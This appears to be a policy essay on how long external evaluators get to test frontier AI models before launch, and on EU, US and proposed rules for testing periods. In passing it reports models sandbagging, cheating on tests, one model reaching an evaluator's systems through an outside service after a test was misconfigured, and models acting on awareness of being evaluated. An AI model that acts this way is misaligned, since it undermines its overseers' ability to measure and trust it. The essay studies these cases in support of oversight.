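In Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1, METR reported that the model did much better on the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic may have trained it on similar tasks. It was still below expert level on the two tests that demand more judgment. The Anthropic researcher whom METR interviewed had the same impression from working with the model. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was likely more capable than any public model at the time, but likely unable to automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR reasoned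 that researchers often must work with sparse or expensive feedback, while the model was strongest where feedback was plentiful and clear.

METR could not check everything Anthropic supplied. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company estimated that it less than doubled overall progress. METR suspected the staff's figures were too high, but examining how Anthropic arrived at such numbers was outside the scope of the test. METR made no estimate of its own for Mythos 5.1.

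Anthropic has had trouble with its own tests too. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so it did not run them on Mythos 5.1. It concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating research, and the biggest factor was the experience of staff who had used the model in their daily work before release. It seems unlikely that an outside group could have produced a decisive test in 10 business days when the developer itself relied on impressions from everyday use.

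METR (2026) also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and published its summary on 22 September. It used five tasks this time, again including the speedrun and the conceptual arguments, and called the evaluation preliminary. METR tried to determine whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. An evaluator can gather some evidence on the first question by giving the model research tasks. The second concerns how fast people at Anthropic had been working, which no amount of access to the model alone can show. METR did not assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies.

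### Mythos 5.2: seven weeks before launch

METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so METR had reached its first conclusions at least 47 days before the launch. Apart from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, this is the longest lead time in the cases described here. METR's observations also came one day after it published its summary on Opus 5.5, which suggests its staff were working on two Anthropic models at about the same time.

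METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can verify. It based this judgment mainly on the model's strong performance in the speedrun and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and a researcher interview. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

The drawback of the long lead time was that METR tested an early snapshot, and Anthropic had seven more weeks to change the model. The summary in the system card also described METR's view in September rather than on launch day. By launch, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on far more internal information, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

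The extra weeks also didn't settle the argument about the model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biology and, tentatively, on misalignment. But he rejected its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating research, citing METR's later assessment.

### Who could change the published text

Anthropic had some control over what METR published about most of these models. For Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, METR drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. METR's page on Mythos 5 does not mention such an arrangement.

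OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's posts on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said both sides informally understood that the review was meant to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. The review led to no changes in METR's conclusions or tone on GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

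Developers may gain more control over what evaluators publish as evaluators rely more on what developers disclose. METR can freely publish conclusions that depend only on public information. Once a conclusion depends on private benchmark scores and interviews, the company that supplied them may be able to stop the evaluator from publishing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments, usually through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A guaranteed number of days would limit developers' influence over timing, but not over scope or publication.

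### Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

There is little comparable information for other companies. miclchen's only entry for Google is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which external groups could test with black-box access for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. miclchen has no entries for xAI, Meta or any Chinese developer.

Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark in 2026, and both Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models early that year, but there is no published figure for how many days before launch the evaluators had. When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do, outsiders can test it for as long as they like, but the public has it at the same time. Nearly everything known about lead times therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be more or less generous than the rest.

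### Whether more time led to stronger conclusions

The table compares tests since August 2025. Where no length appears, the evaluator did not state one in its summary.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | What it could conclude | What it could not conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | METR | 4 weeks' lead, 3 weeks' work | Low risk from this model and modest improvements on it | Risk from larger advances |
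| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks' work | Low-risk incremental improvement | Precise time horizon |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute and Apollo | 3 working days (UK), under 12 days (Apollo) | Apollo gave no formal assessment | Apollo: whether the model schemes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | METR | "Limited" window | Time horizon of at least 16 hours | Useful upper limit |
| Claude Mythos 5 | METR | – | Likely unable to automate research projects of several weeks | Upper bound from tests |
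| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | Not significantly beyond the best existing models | Reliable time horizon |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | – | Above earlier models on three of four sets of biology questions | Strength of safeguards, which it tested after the preview began |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | Likely above public models, below experts in research judgment | Size of the boost to researchers |
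| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | Preliminary evidence on AI research | Alignment, which it did not assess |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | At least 47 days' lead | Substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks | Whether it could fully automate AI research, though METR thought this unlikely |

These cases give some support for longer windows. METR's firm conclusion about GPT-5 came from one of the longer tests, and Apollo cited limited time as a reason for not assessing Opus 4.6. But METR was about as firm on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after two weeks as on GPT-5 after three, and it was less certain about Mythos 5.2 despite a much longer lead time.

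The biggest problem with the comparison is that the models became much more capable over the same period. GPT-5's time horizon of about two hours was well within the range of METR's tasks, while the models of 2026 were near or beyond the top of that range. METR would still have had no upper bound for Mythos 5 after three weeks with the same 38 tasks, and it might have reached much the same conclusion about GPT-5 in only one week.

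Models have also become more likely to act on an awareness that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for how often this awareness shaped something a model did in the company's automated audits. The share rose from 32% for Opus 5 to 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said little about how much the awareness changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. An evaluator who had twice as long with Mythos 5.2 as with Opus 5 might therefore be less sure about its motives despite the extra time.

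METR's methods changed too. In January 2026, METR revised its task collection. The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by more than half and cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% (METR, 2026), though the time METR had with each model before launch had not changed.

The evaluators were also answering different questions. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, the UK institute judged Claude Opus 5 modestly worse than Mythos 5 at cyberattacks overall, but still able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside. Ranking a new model against an older one is fairly quick when the tests already exist. Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder, and requires tasks that it fails because it lacks the ability.

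Finally, developers did not assign the windows at random. A company may allow more time for a model it is worried about, and such a model is also harder to assess. It may allow less for a small upgrade, where an evaluator can reuse earlier work. Either practice would make long windows look less useful than they are. An evaluator could get better evidence from a single model by recording its conclusions after 5, 10 and 20 business days, with the same tasks and information from the developer, and publishing how much those conclusions changed.

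## Rules and proposals that set a number of days

Two periods of almost the same length recur in the rules and proposals, but one is a minimum and the other a maximum. The EU's Code of Practice and a standard written by evaluators both give at least 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. The US executive order of June 2026 and a plan from the head of Google DeepMind both give up to 30 calendar days. A developer that gave its testers one week would therefore fall short of the minimum but stay within the maximum.

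### At least 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harms that come with very high capability) from their most advanced general-purpose models. The Act itself sets no testing period, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, suggests one. Its appendix on evaluations, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Charnock and colleagues treat this as a requirement, but under the quoted wording a developer could argue that a particular risk or test needs less time.

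The 20 days are the length of an evaluation. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the EU market, so the evaluation has to come before launch, but it could end weeks earlier. The Code also sets a deadline of two weeks before launch for the company's general safety framework, not for tests of the model. The lighter tests that signatories run during development, at points they choose in advance, do not have to meet the appendix's standards.

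According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators might need four weeks because in one to three weeks they can often find only obvious weaknesses, using public benchmarks and basic prompting. They usually have no time to design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs. This argument assumes that staffing stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. That may not hold for a small organisation. A team that divides 20 days equally between two models spends no more effort on each than it would in 10 days on one.

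The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators, gives a similar reason in *AEF-1*, its December 2025 standard setting minimum conditions for their work. As quoted by miclchen, *AEF-1* states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation when the system is substantially new. The figure therefore does not cover small upgrades, where evaluators can reuse earlier work, as METR did with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

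AEF-1 applies to the evaluators that adopt it. They cannot make a developer give them four weeks, but they can report that they had less. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, promises in its Principles and Practices for Model Assessment to disclose its access window and to explain how any shortage of access or resources probably affected its judgment of the risk. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results. Disclosing the access window lets readers give less weight to conclusions based on short testing, such as the eight days SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

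Few known lead times reach the Code's figure of 20 business days. METR had exactly 20 business days with GPT-5, more with Claude Mythos 5.2, and 10 with Claude Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

### Exemptions and enforcement in the EU

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, and to give those evaluators adequate access. That access can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, which is much more than most evaluators have had.

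Under one of the two exemptions, a developer does not need external evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, a judgment based partly on comparable benchmark scores, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This avoids repeating a full external evaluation for every minor update, but it could let a more dangerous model through if the benchmarks are too easy. Suppose an old model and a new one both solve 98% of one-hour tasks, while the new one is far better at 40-hour tasks. Comparing them on the one-hour tasks would show no difference. The developer would have to compare them on long tasks that the older model fails, and few of those exist.

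The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite reasonable efforts. It depends on who counts as qualified, which was still under discussion almost a year after the Code came out. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, the AI Office (the Commission's body for enforcing these rules) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified external evaluators should be. Strict criteria would make the tests more credible, but they would also reduce the already small number of eligible evaluators and make the exemption easier to claim.

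The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can request information or access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its powers where talks are not enough. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. This power could matter more for long tests than the threat of a fine, because the office could start an evaluation without waiting for the next launch.

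Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the testing rules. Meta has not signed. It still has to comply with the Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way, without using the figure of 20 business days.

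METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 after enforcement began, and its short access suggests that the Code has not made four weeks the normal period for every outside evaluator. This does not prove that Anthropic broke the Code, because the four-week figure covers "most" risks and methods, other evaluators may have had longer, and Anthropic may have relied on an exemption.

If an assessment finds an unacceptable risk, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again. But the developer decides what counts as acceptable, using criteria it sets in advance. An external evaluator who disagrees cannot stop the launch, though the Commission can intervene.

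### Up to 30 days in the US executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, who would use the early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

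The 30 days are therefore counted back from the limited release rather than the public launch. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 July, gives it to trusted partners on 31 July and launches it publicly on 31 August. The government has 61 days before the public launch, but the order covers only the first 30. Giving the government the model one week before the limited release would also be within "up to 30 days".

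The scheme covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using classified benchmarks. A model that was very good at automating AI research but unremarkable at hacking might not qualify. The order also does not guarantee any time to METR, Apollo or other private evaluators.

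The number of days changed late in the process. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House seemed ready to sign a nearly identical draft in late May but abruptly postponed it. That draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also gave the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, a role in the consultations.

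In the invented schedule used earlier, 14 days would be too few for a 19-day run, and 30 days would allow one run but no repeat. With 90 days, an evaluator could repeat the run twice and have almost four weeks left.

A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule, because the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or approval of new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but describes it as a significant change and the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. A company that wants good relations with the government may find it hard not to take part.

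The agencies finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether developers must offer a minimum number of days, or what the government does if a test is unfinished. The order itself contains no rule on either point, or on what happens if a test finds a danger. One complaint is that the secrecy favours large firms, because companies in regular contact with the agencies can learn the terms and plan around them, while a smaller developer may not know until late in development whether its model would qualify.

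### From voluntary sharing to a required pass

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry regulates itself under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models for testing up to the same 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US.

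The plan covers more risks than the executive order. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would set benchmark scores above which a model counts as "Frontier-class", regardless of where the developer is based or whether the weights are public. Weaker models, including most of those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

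The industry would provide most of the body's money, and the body would at first develop its tests in consultation with the companies whose models it tests. Hassabis wants it to create its own secret tests later, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. Until then, the companies would have considerable influence over what counts as a pass. There is a practical case for accepting this, since much of the expertise is inside the companies and the tests need a lot of computing power. Their influence would be less worrying if the board, which would include independent experts, had the final say over the tests and the pass marks.

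Hassabis gave no date for the compulsory stage and did not explain how to decide whether the tests were good enough. He also did not say whether the 30-day limit would still apply. If it did, someone would have to decide what happens to a model that has neither passed nor failed when the 30 days end.

### When the days run out

A rule can either keep the model off the market until it passes the test, or set a testing period after which the developer may launch even if the evaluator has not finished.

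On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed a deadline for government testing in a blueprint for federal legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the proposal. The most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called, before public release. The law would set the deadline, but the blueprint gives no number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could launch without penalty.

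CAISI could not block a launch even if it finished on time and found a serious danger. It would recommend safeguards, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. Khan objects that this is not really a gate, and that publishing a warning does not prevent a catastrophe. She sees some value in preventing any single government office from censoring a product, but thinks losing any hard stop makes the system meaningfully less safe.

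Khan's other main objection is that CAISI is more likely to miss the deadline when it is busy, so the requirement would be weakest when several important models arrived together. A draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks the main difficulties at that level of funding would be hiring experts whom AI companies can pay more and setting up secure computing for classified work. She suggests more funding, or a limited extension when CAISI misses a deadline.

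Suppose the law allows 30 days and a test takes 35. Under OpenAI's clock, the developer can launch on day 30, five days before the result arrives. Under a gate, the developer can launch on day 35 if the model passes. An extension of up to 10 days would also move the launch to day 35, but a test that needed 50 days would still be unfinished when the extension ended on day 40.

The two designs also give developers different reasons to cooperate. With a clock, a developer loses nothing if the evaluator is slow, and a low usage cap or a badly documented interface could even help the developer avoid an unwelcome result. With a gate, the same obstacles delay the developer's launch. However, a regulator with a gate may be too cautious, since the public will blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. A clock could remove some of the developer's advantage from slow testing by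 starting only when the evaluator has working access and pausing whenever that access fails.

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a plan that Khan compares to the way the Federal Aviation Administration tests aircraft. Under the plan, the government could block a model that failed testing or reverse its deployment. This power answers the objection that a warning alone stops nothing, but using it requires a clear idea of what counts as failure.

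METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard that can be for long tasks. Under a 100-hour limit on the time horizon, the model would have passed if METR counted runs with cheating as failures or excluded them, but failed if it counted them as successes. A regulator would have to choose the counting method in advance or accept that experts could reasonably disagree about the result. Gates seem better suited to tests with a clear outcome, such as whether a safeguard blocks a known attack.

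A law could also combine the two designs. The regulator could stop a model if it found a serious danger within 30 days, and the developer could launch if the regulator found none in that time. This would avoid an indefinite wait, but it would treat an unfinished test as a pass.

State legislatures have mostly relied on disclosure instead. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act sets a minimum testing time. In California, large developers must publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model when they deploy it, including how far outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both SB 53 and the EU Code, so one company document might largely satisfy both, but only the Code specifies a number of days.

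OpenAI's blueprint would turn requirements like these into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override the state laws long before CAISI has the staff and methods to carry out the federal requirements. Developers might then be free of state disclosure rules before the federal test is available.

| Scheme | Period | Tester | If the test is unfinished | If it finds a danger |
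| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code (for signatories) | At least 20 business days for most evaluations, before the EU launch | Developer and external evaluators | Developer must complete its assessment first | Developer adds safeguards and reassesses; the Commission can intervene |
| AEF-1 (for evaluators that adopt it) | Often at least 20 business days for new kinds of system | Independent evaluators | SecureBio's practice is to report the shortage | SecureBio's practice is to keep unfavourable results in its report |
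| US executive order (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal government | No rule in the order | No rule in the order |
| Hassabis (voluntary, then compulsory) | Up to 30 days before release | New standards body | Not settled | No US deployment in the compulsory stage |
| OpenAI's blueprint (compulsory) | Legal deadline, with no number yet | CAISI | Developer may launch | Developer publishes the findings and decides |

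### Whether the periods suit long tasks

The EU Code dates from July 2025, a month before the launch of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. The Code's minimum of 20 business days covers evaluations in general, from chemistry questions to tests of AI agents, with no separate provision for runs that last a week or more. One of its opening recitals says the rules should be interpreted by their purpose, so that they stay relevant as AI advances. The AI Office could cite this recital, and the fact that the figure is a minimum, to argue that a particular long test needs more than 20 days. A developer could reply that the Code also describes 20 days as appropriate in most cases.

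AEF-1 comes closer to addressing the problem because it bases its number of days on the stages of the work and how new the system is. A model that works for days without help and exposes faults that no earlier model reached would be a good example of a new system. But the number of days is the same whether the longest test run takes an hour or three weeks.

Under the executive order, the NSA could include long cyber tasks in its classified benchmarks, like the UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. But the order was designed to identify models with dangerous cyber capabilities and give defenders a head start. It would produce little evidence on whether a model can carry out a research project lasting several weeks, which was the main question in most of METR's recent evaluations.

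Hassabis wants the standards body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, replacing those that have become too easy. That pace is about right if the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported. It would also be expensive, because timing people on the tasks would take twice as long after each doubling. The body would have to start timing people on the next set of tests before it had finished using the current one.

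OpenAI's blueprint includes the risk that AI speeds up its own development, the one most closely tied to long tasks. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure this, and that the blueprint leaves CAISI to develop one later with the companies' help. So CAISI could miss a deadline even with enough staff, because nobody had yet worked out how to do the test.

None of these schemes ties the number of days to the length of the longest run. A rule could, for example, allow six days for set-up and review plus twice the length of that run, which leaves time for one full repeat. If the longest run took 19 days, evaluators would get 44 days. Evaluators could delay a launch under such a rule by choosing longer runs than they need, so someone would have to approve the test plan before the developer handed over the model.

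## Arguments for and against a fixed lead time

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for giving evaluators at least 20 business days. They argue that three weeks or less leaves little time to design, debug and repeat tests, and conclude that evaluators with more time would miss fewer dangerous abilities. Evaluators would also raise fewer false alarms, because they could repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

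An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows why tests need debugging. AISI misconfigured a cyber test so that no model could solve it. The model being tested tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. AISI also revised its automated check for cheating several times to reduce false alarms, and warns that the check may still miss cases.

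Charnock and colleagues base the three-week threshold on past evaluations and talks with experts, not on an experiment that gave evaluators the same model for different lengths of time. Apollo found sandbagging in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in less than a week, which is a partial counterexample. The argument also depends on the paper's assumption that staffing stays constant.

One counterargument is that deeper access to a model can replace some of the lead time, which Charnock and colleagues accept. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator who can only sample its answers needs thousands of tries to estimate the rate. An evaluator who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word may need only a few queries. Seeing these probabilities helps much less with a long task, where the outcome depends on thousands of steps. Evaluators also need time to use deeper access,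 so beyond some point a developer has to provide both access and time.

### Time to act on what the tests find

A second argument is that developers need time to repair the faults that testing finds. A developer can repair a fault before anyone outside has used the model only if it learns of the fault before launch, so the lead time has to cover the repair and a retest as well as the test itself. With a lead time of 28 calendar days, for example, an evaluator might spend 18 days testing, the developer might spend six making repairs, and the evaluator might spend the last four checking them.

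A fault found late can harm a developer more than waiting would have. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) describes how another company discovered a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 and alerted US officials. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. *Kicking the Tires* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), had argued a month earlier that a voluntary testing period would help developers avoid a public backlash for knowingly releasing a dangerous model.

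No one can know whether another week of testing would have uncovered the Fable 5 jailbreak. A few evaluators try far fewer approaches than the public does, so some faults will appear only after launch, however long the test lasts. This is a good reason to keep testing after launch, but the faults that evaluators can find are still worth fixing.

### Equal terms, and time already in the schedule

A developer that waits four weeks on its own may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each company then has a reason to shorten its tests, even if all of them would prefer longer ones. A common rule removes the rival's advantage. It would also make the government's treatment of developers more predictable. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities to Fable 5 but received a vastly different official response, and that decisions like these look political even if they are not.

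A fixed lead time does not guarantee equal testing. One developer could give evaluators generous usage limits and the model's chain of thought, while another gives them a slow connection and little else. A 28-day lead time also burdens a company that launches small updates often more than one that launches a large model once a year, unless the rule exempts small updates.

Developers already leave some time for outsiders. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a few customers received Claude Opus 4.6 days before the public did. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran the model on its legal benchmark and had experienced lawyers try it. Staff at bolt.new, which makes an app-building tool, had a shared document full of test apps and observations by the end of the first day. Before the same launch, the UK institute had three working days and Apollo gave no formal assessment.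 If customers can use an unreleased model for several days, safety evaluators could work alongside them without delaying the launch.

The example supports guaranteeing only a short lead time. Anthropic calls the customers' window tight and measures it in days, which doesn't show that the schedule has room for four weeks. Customers also offer the company benefits such as product feedback and praise it can publish on launch day, while a safety evaluator may give it a reason to postpone the launch.

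### What a delay costs

The commercial objection is that a model earns money from the public only after its launch, and its lead over competitors is short. If each week of waiting costs a lot and the extra testing rarely changes the decision to launch, the developer should not wait.

Delaying a release costs a developer less than the new model's full revenue, because the old model stays on sale. If the new model would bring in $5 million a day more than the old one, 14 extra days would cost at most $70 million, and less if customers bought it two weeks later. A developer can also avoid some of the delay by giving testers a checkpoint earlier. The added delay should also be measured against current practice. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, so a guaranteed 20 business days would have added at most two calendar weeks.

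Suppose the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are three months ahead of the best Chinese model with downloadable weights. If a rule delayed the closed models by 28 days and did not apply to Chinese developers, their three-month lead could shrink by almost a third. Two weeks of extra delay would shrink it by about a sixth.

The more immediate competitor is another leading developer, which may be only weeks or days behind. A rule that covers both companies delays both launches, so their order stays the same unless one is better prepared. A fixed delay also need not reduce the number of launches per year. The remaining drawback is that users, including people who would use the product to find and fix security flaws, wait longer for a better one.

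Sexton also worries that frontier models come out every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. The risk of a long delay is smaller if the developer is allowed to launch when a fixed period ends.

### The tested model and the launched model

A longer lead time, such as the seven weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.2, gives the developer more time to change the model after handing it to testers. Charnock and colleagues count this among the main drawbacks of a 20-day period. Anthropic also uses feedback from early customers to decide which version to ship, so a model may still be changing in the last days before launch.

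The developer could freeze the model for the whole period, but it would then have to hold back repairs, even for faults the evaluator had just found. Dividing the test seems better. In a 28-day period, the evaluator could spend the first 21 days running long tasks on an early checkpoint and the last seven repeating some shorter tests on the launch version. Matching scores would suggest that the earlier results still apply, although they could not rule out a change that appears only on long tasks. If the scores differed, the evaluator would have little time to find out why.

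How much a later change to the model matters depends on the test. New training on which requests to refuse could make last week's test of the safeguards useless, but would probably have little effect on the model's measured time horizon. Evaluators can also leave a margin in their conclusions, as METR did when it said its finding on GPT-5 also covered modest improvements. The developer would help by listing what it changed and keeping the tested checkpoint available after launch. Charnock and colleagues consider stable access to the same model important for independent replication.

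### Leaks and the double-blind pilot

A longer lead time gives outside evaluators more days of access, which increases the risk that they leak a company's secrets, misuse the model or give an attacker a way in. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) lists model theft, manipulation and theft of data among the threats to remote evaluations. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

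The kind of access probably matters more than the number of days. With black-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. An evaluator who can see probabilities may be able to work out details such as the model's size within the first week. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk with ordinary precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of each user's activity. Developers that already share unreleased models with customers accept some of this risk for commercial reasons.

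In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of a technical safeguard. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluators could not see a Gemini model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from the benchmark maker MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software that coordinated the work, which it describes in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

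The tests ran in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud provider cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes the procedure. The enclave first produces a signed fingerprint of its software, so both sides can check that it is running what they agreed on. The developer then sends in the model and the evaluator the questions. The enclave runs their code only after both have approved it, then releases the results and shuts down. The protection adds less than 5% to the computing work.

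This addresses the fear that an evaluator will copy the weights. It also stops the developer from training on the test questions, which was Google's main concern. Contracts already forbid such training, but a company can still train on test data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. An evaluator with few long tasks could gain more from keeping them secret than from an extra week of testing, because it could reuse them on the next model.

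The pilot does not show that developers can keep an unreleased model secret. AVERI's staff could read the model's answers, so they could have told others what it could do. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also been previewed more than a year before the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)*.

The model was also small, ran on one graphics processor and only answered prompts, while a long-horizon test of a frontier model needs many processors and software tools for days. Trask and colleagues leave larger models to future work. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Unless the two sides finish these before the model arrives, setting up the safeguard could use up much of the time it is supposed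 to protect.

### Too few people to use the days

A longer lead time produces more knowledge only if evaluators are free to use it. If their number stays the same, they may just spread the same work over more days. Sexton reports that CAISI had a budget of $15 million and considers this too small to assess models reliably and systematically. The memo calls for at least $100 million a year, the amount in the draft federal bill.

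If a team of eight people works 240 days a year and has to test 24 models a year, evenly spaced launches bring a new model every 10 business days. With a lead time of 10 business days, all eight people work on each model, which gets 80 person-days of testing. With a lead time of 20 business days, the team always has two models at once and puts four people on each, so each model still gets 80 person-days.

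The longer period would nevertheless help with work that needs calendar time more than people. A seven-day run can continue while most of the team is busy with another model, and an expert who is away in the first week may be free in the third. A guaranteed period would also make planning easier and might persuade funders to pay for more staff. Sexton discusses another source of capacity, licensed private auditors whom the developers would pay. They could hire faster than the government, but an auditor that depends on a developer's fees may be reluctant to report bad news.

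The developer also needs engineers to set up access, answer questions and monitor the evaluators' use of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that it appoint one person to coordinate this work and follow an agreed standard, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. This would help even if the lead time stayed the same.

### False reassurance

A fixed lead time might make people less careful. Customers and politicians may take four weeks of independent testing as proof that a model is safe, though no current test can prove that. They might then trust the model more than they would have after an obviously hurried test.

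Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing how long they had and what they did not test. Sexton also insists that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and wants oversight to continue after launch. These measures help readers who misunderstand a result, but they do not help when the evaluators are wrong, for instance because the model recognised the test and behaved better than it would elsewhere.

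AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for this kind of evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved differently in those cases. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it can act as usual even when it is certain. The figure also does not show how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it did so as often in real jobs, its good behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour in those jobs, because the suspicion would be present in both.

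The 43% from Anthropic's audits, which cheema discusses, is narrower because it counts only transcripts in which readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of being tested to a choice. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them does not show how often the model suspected a test but behaved as usual.

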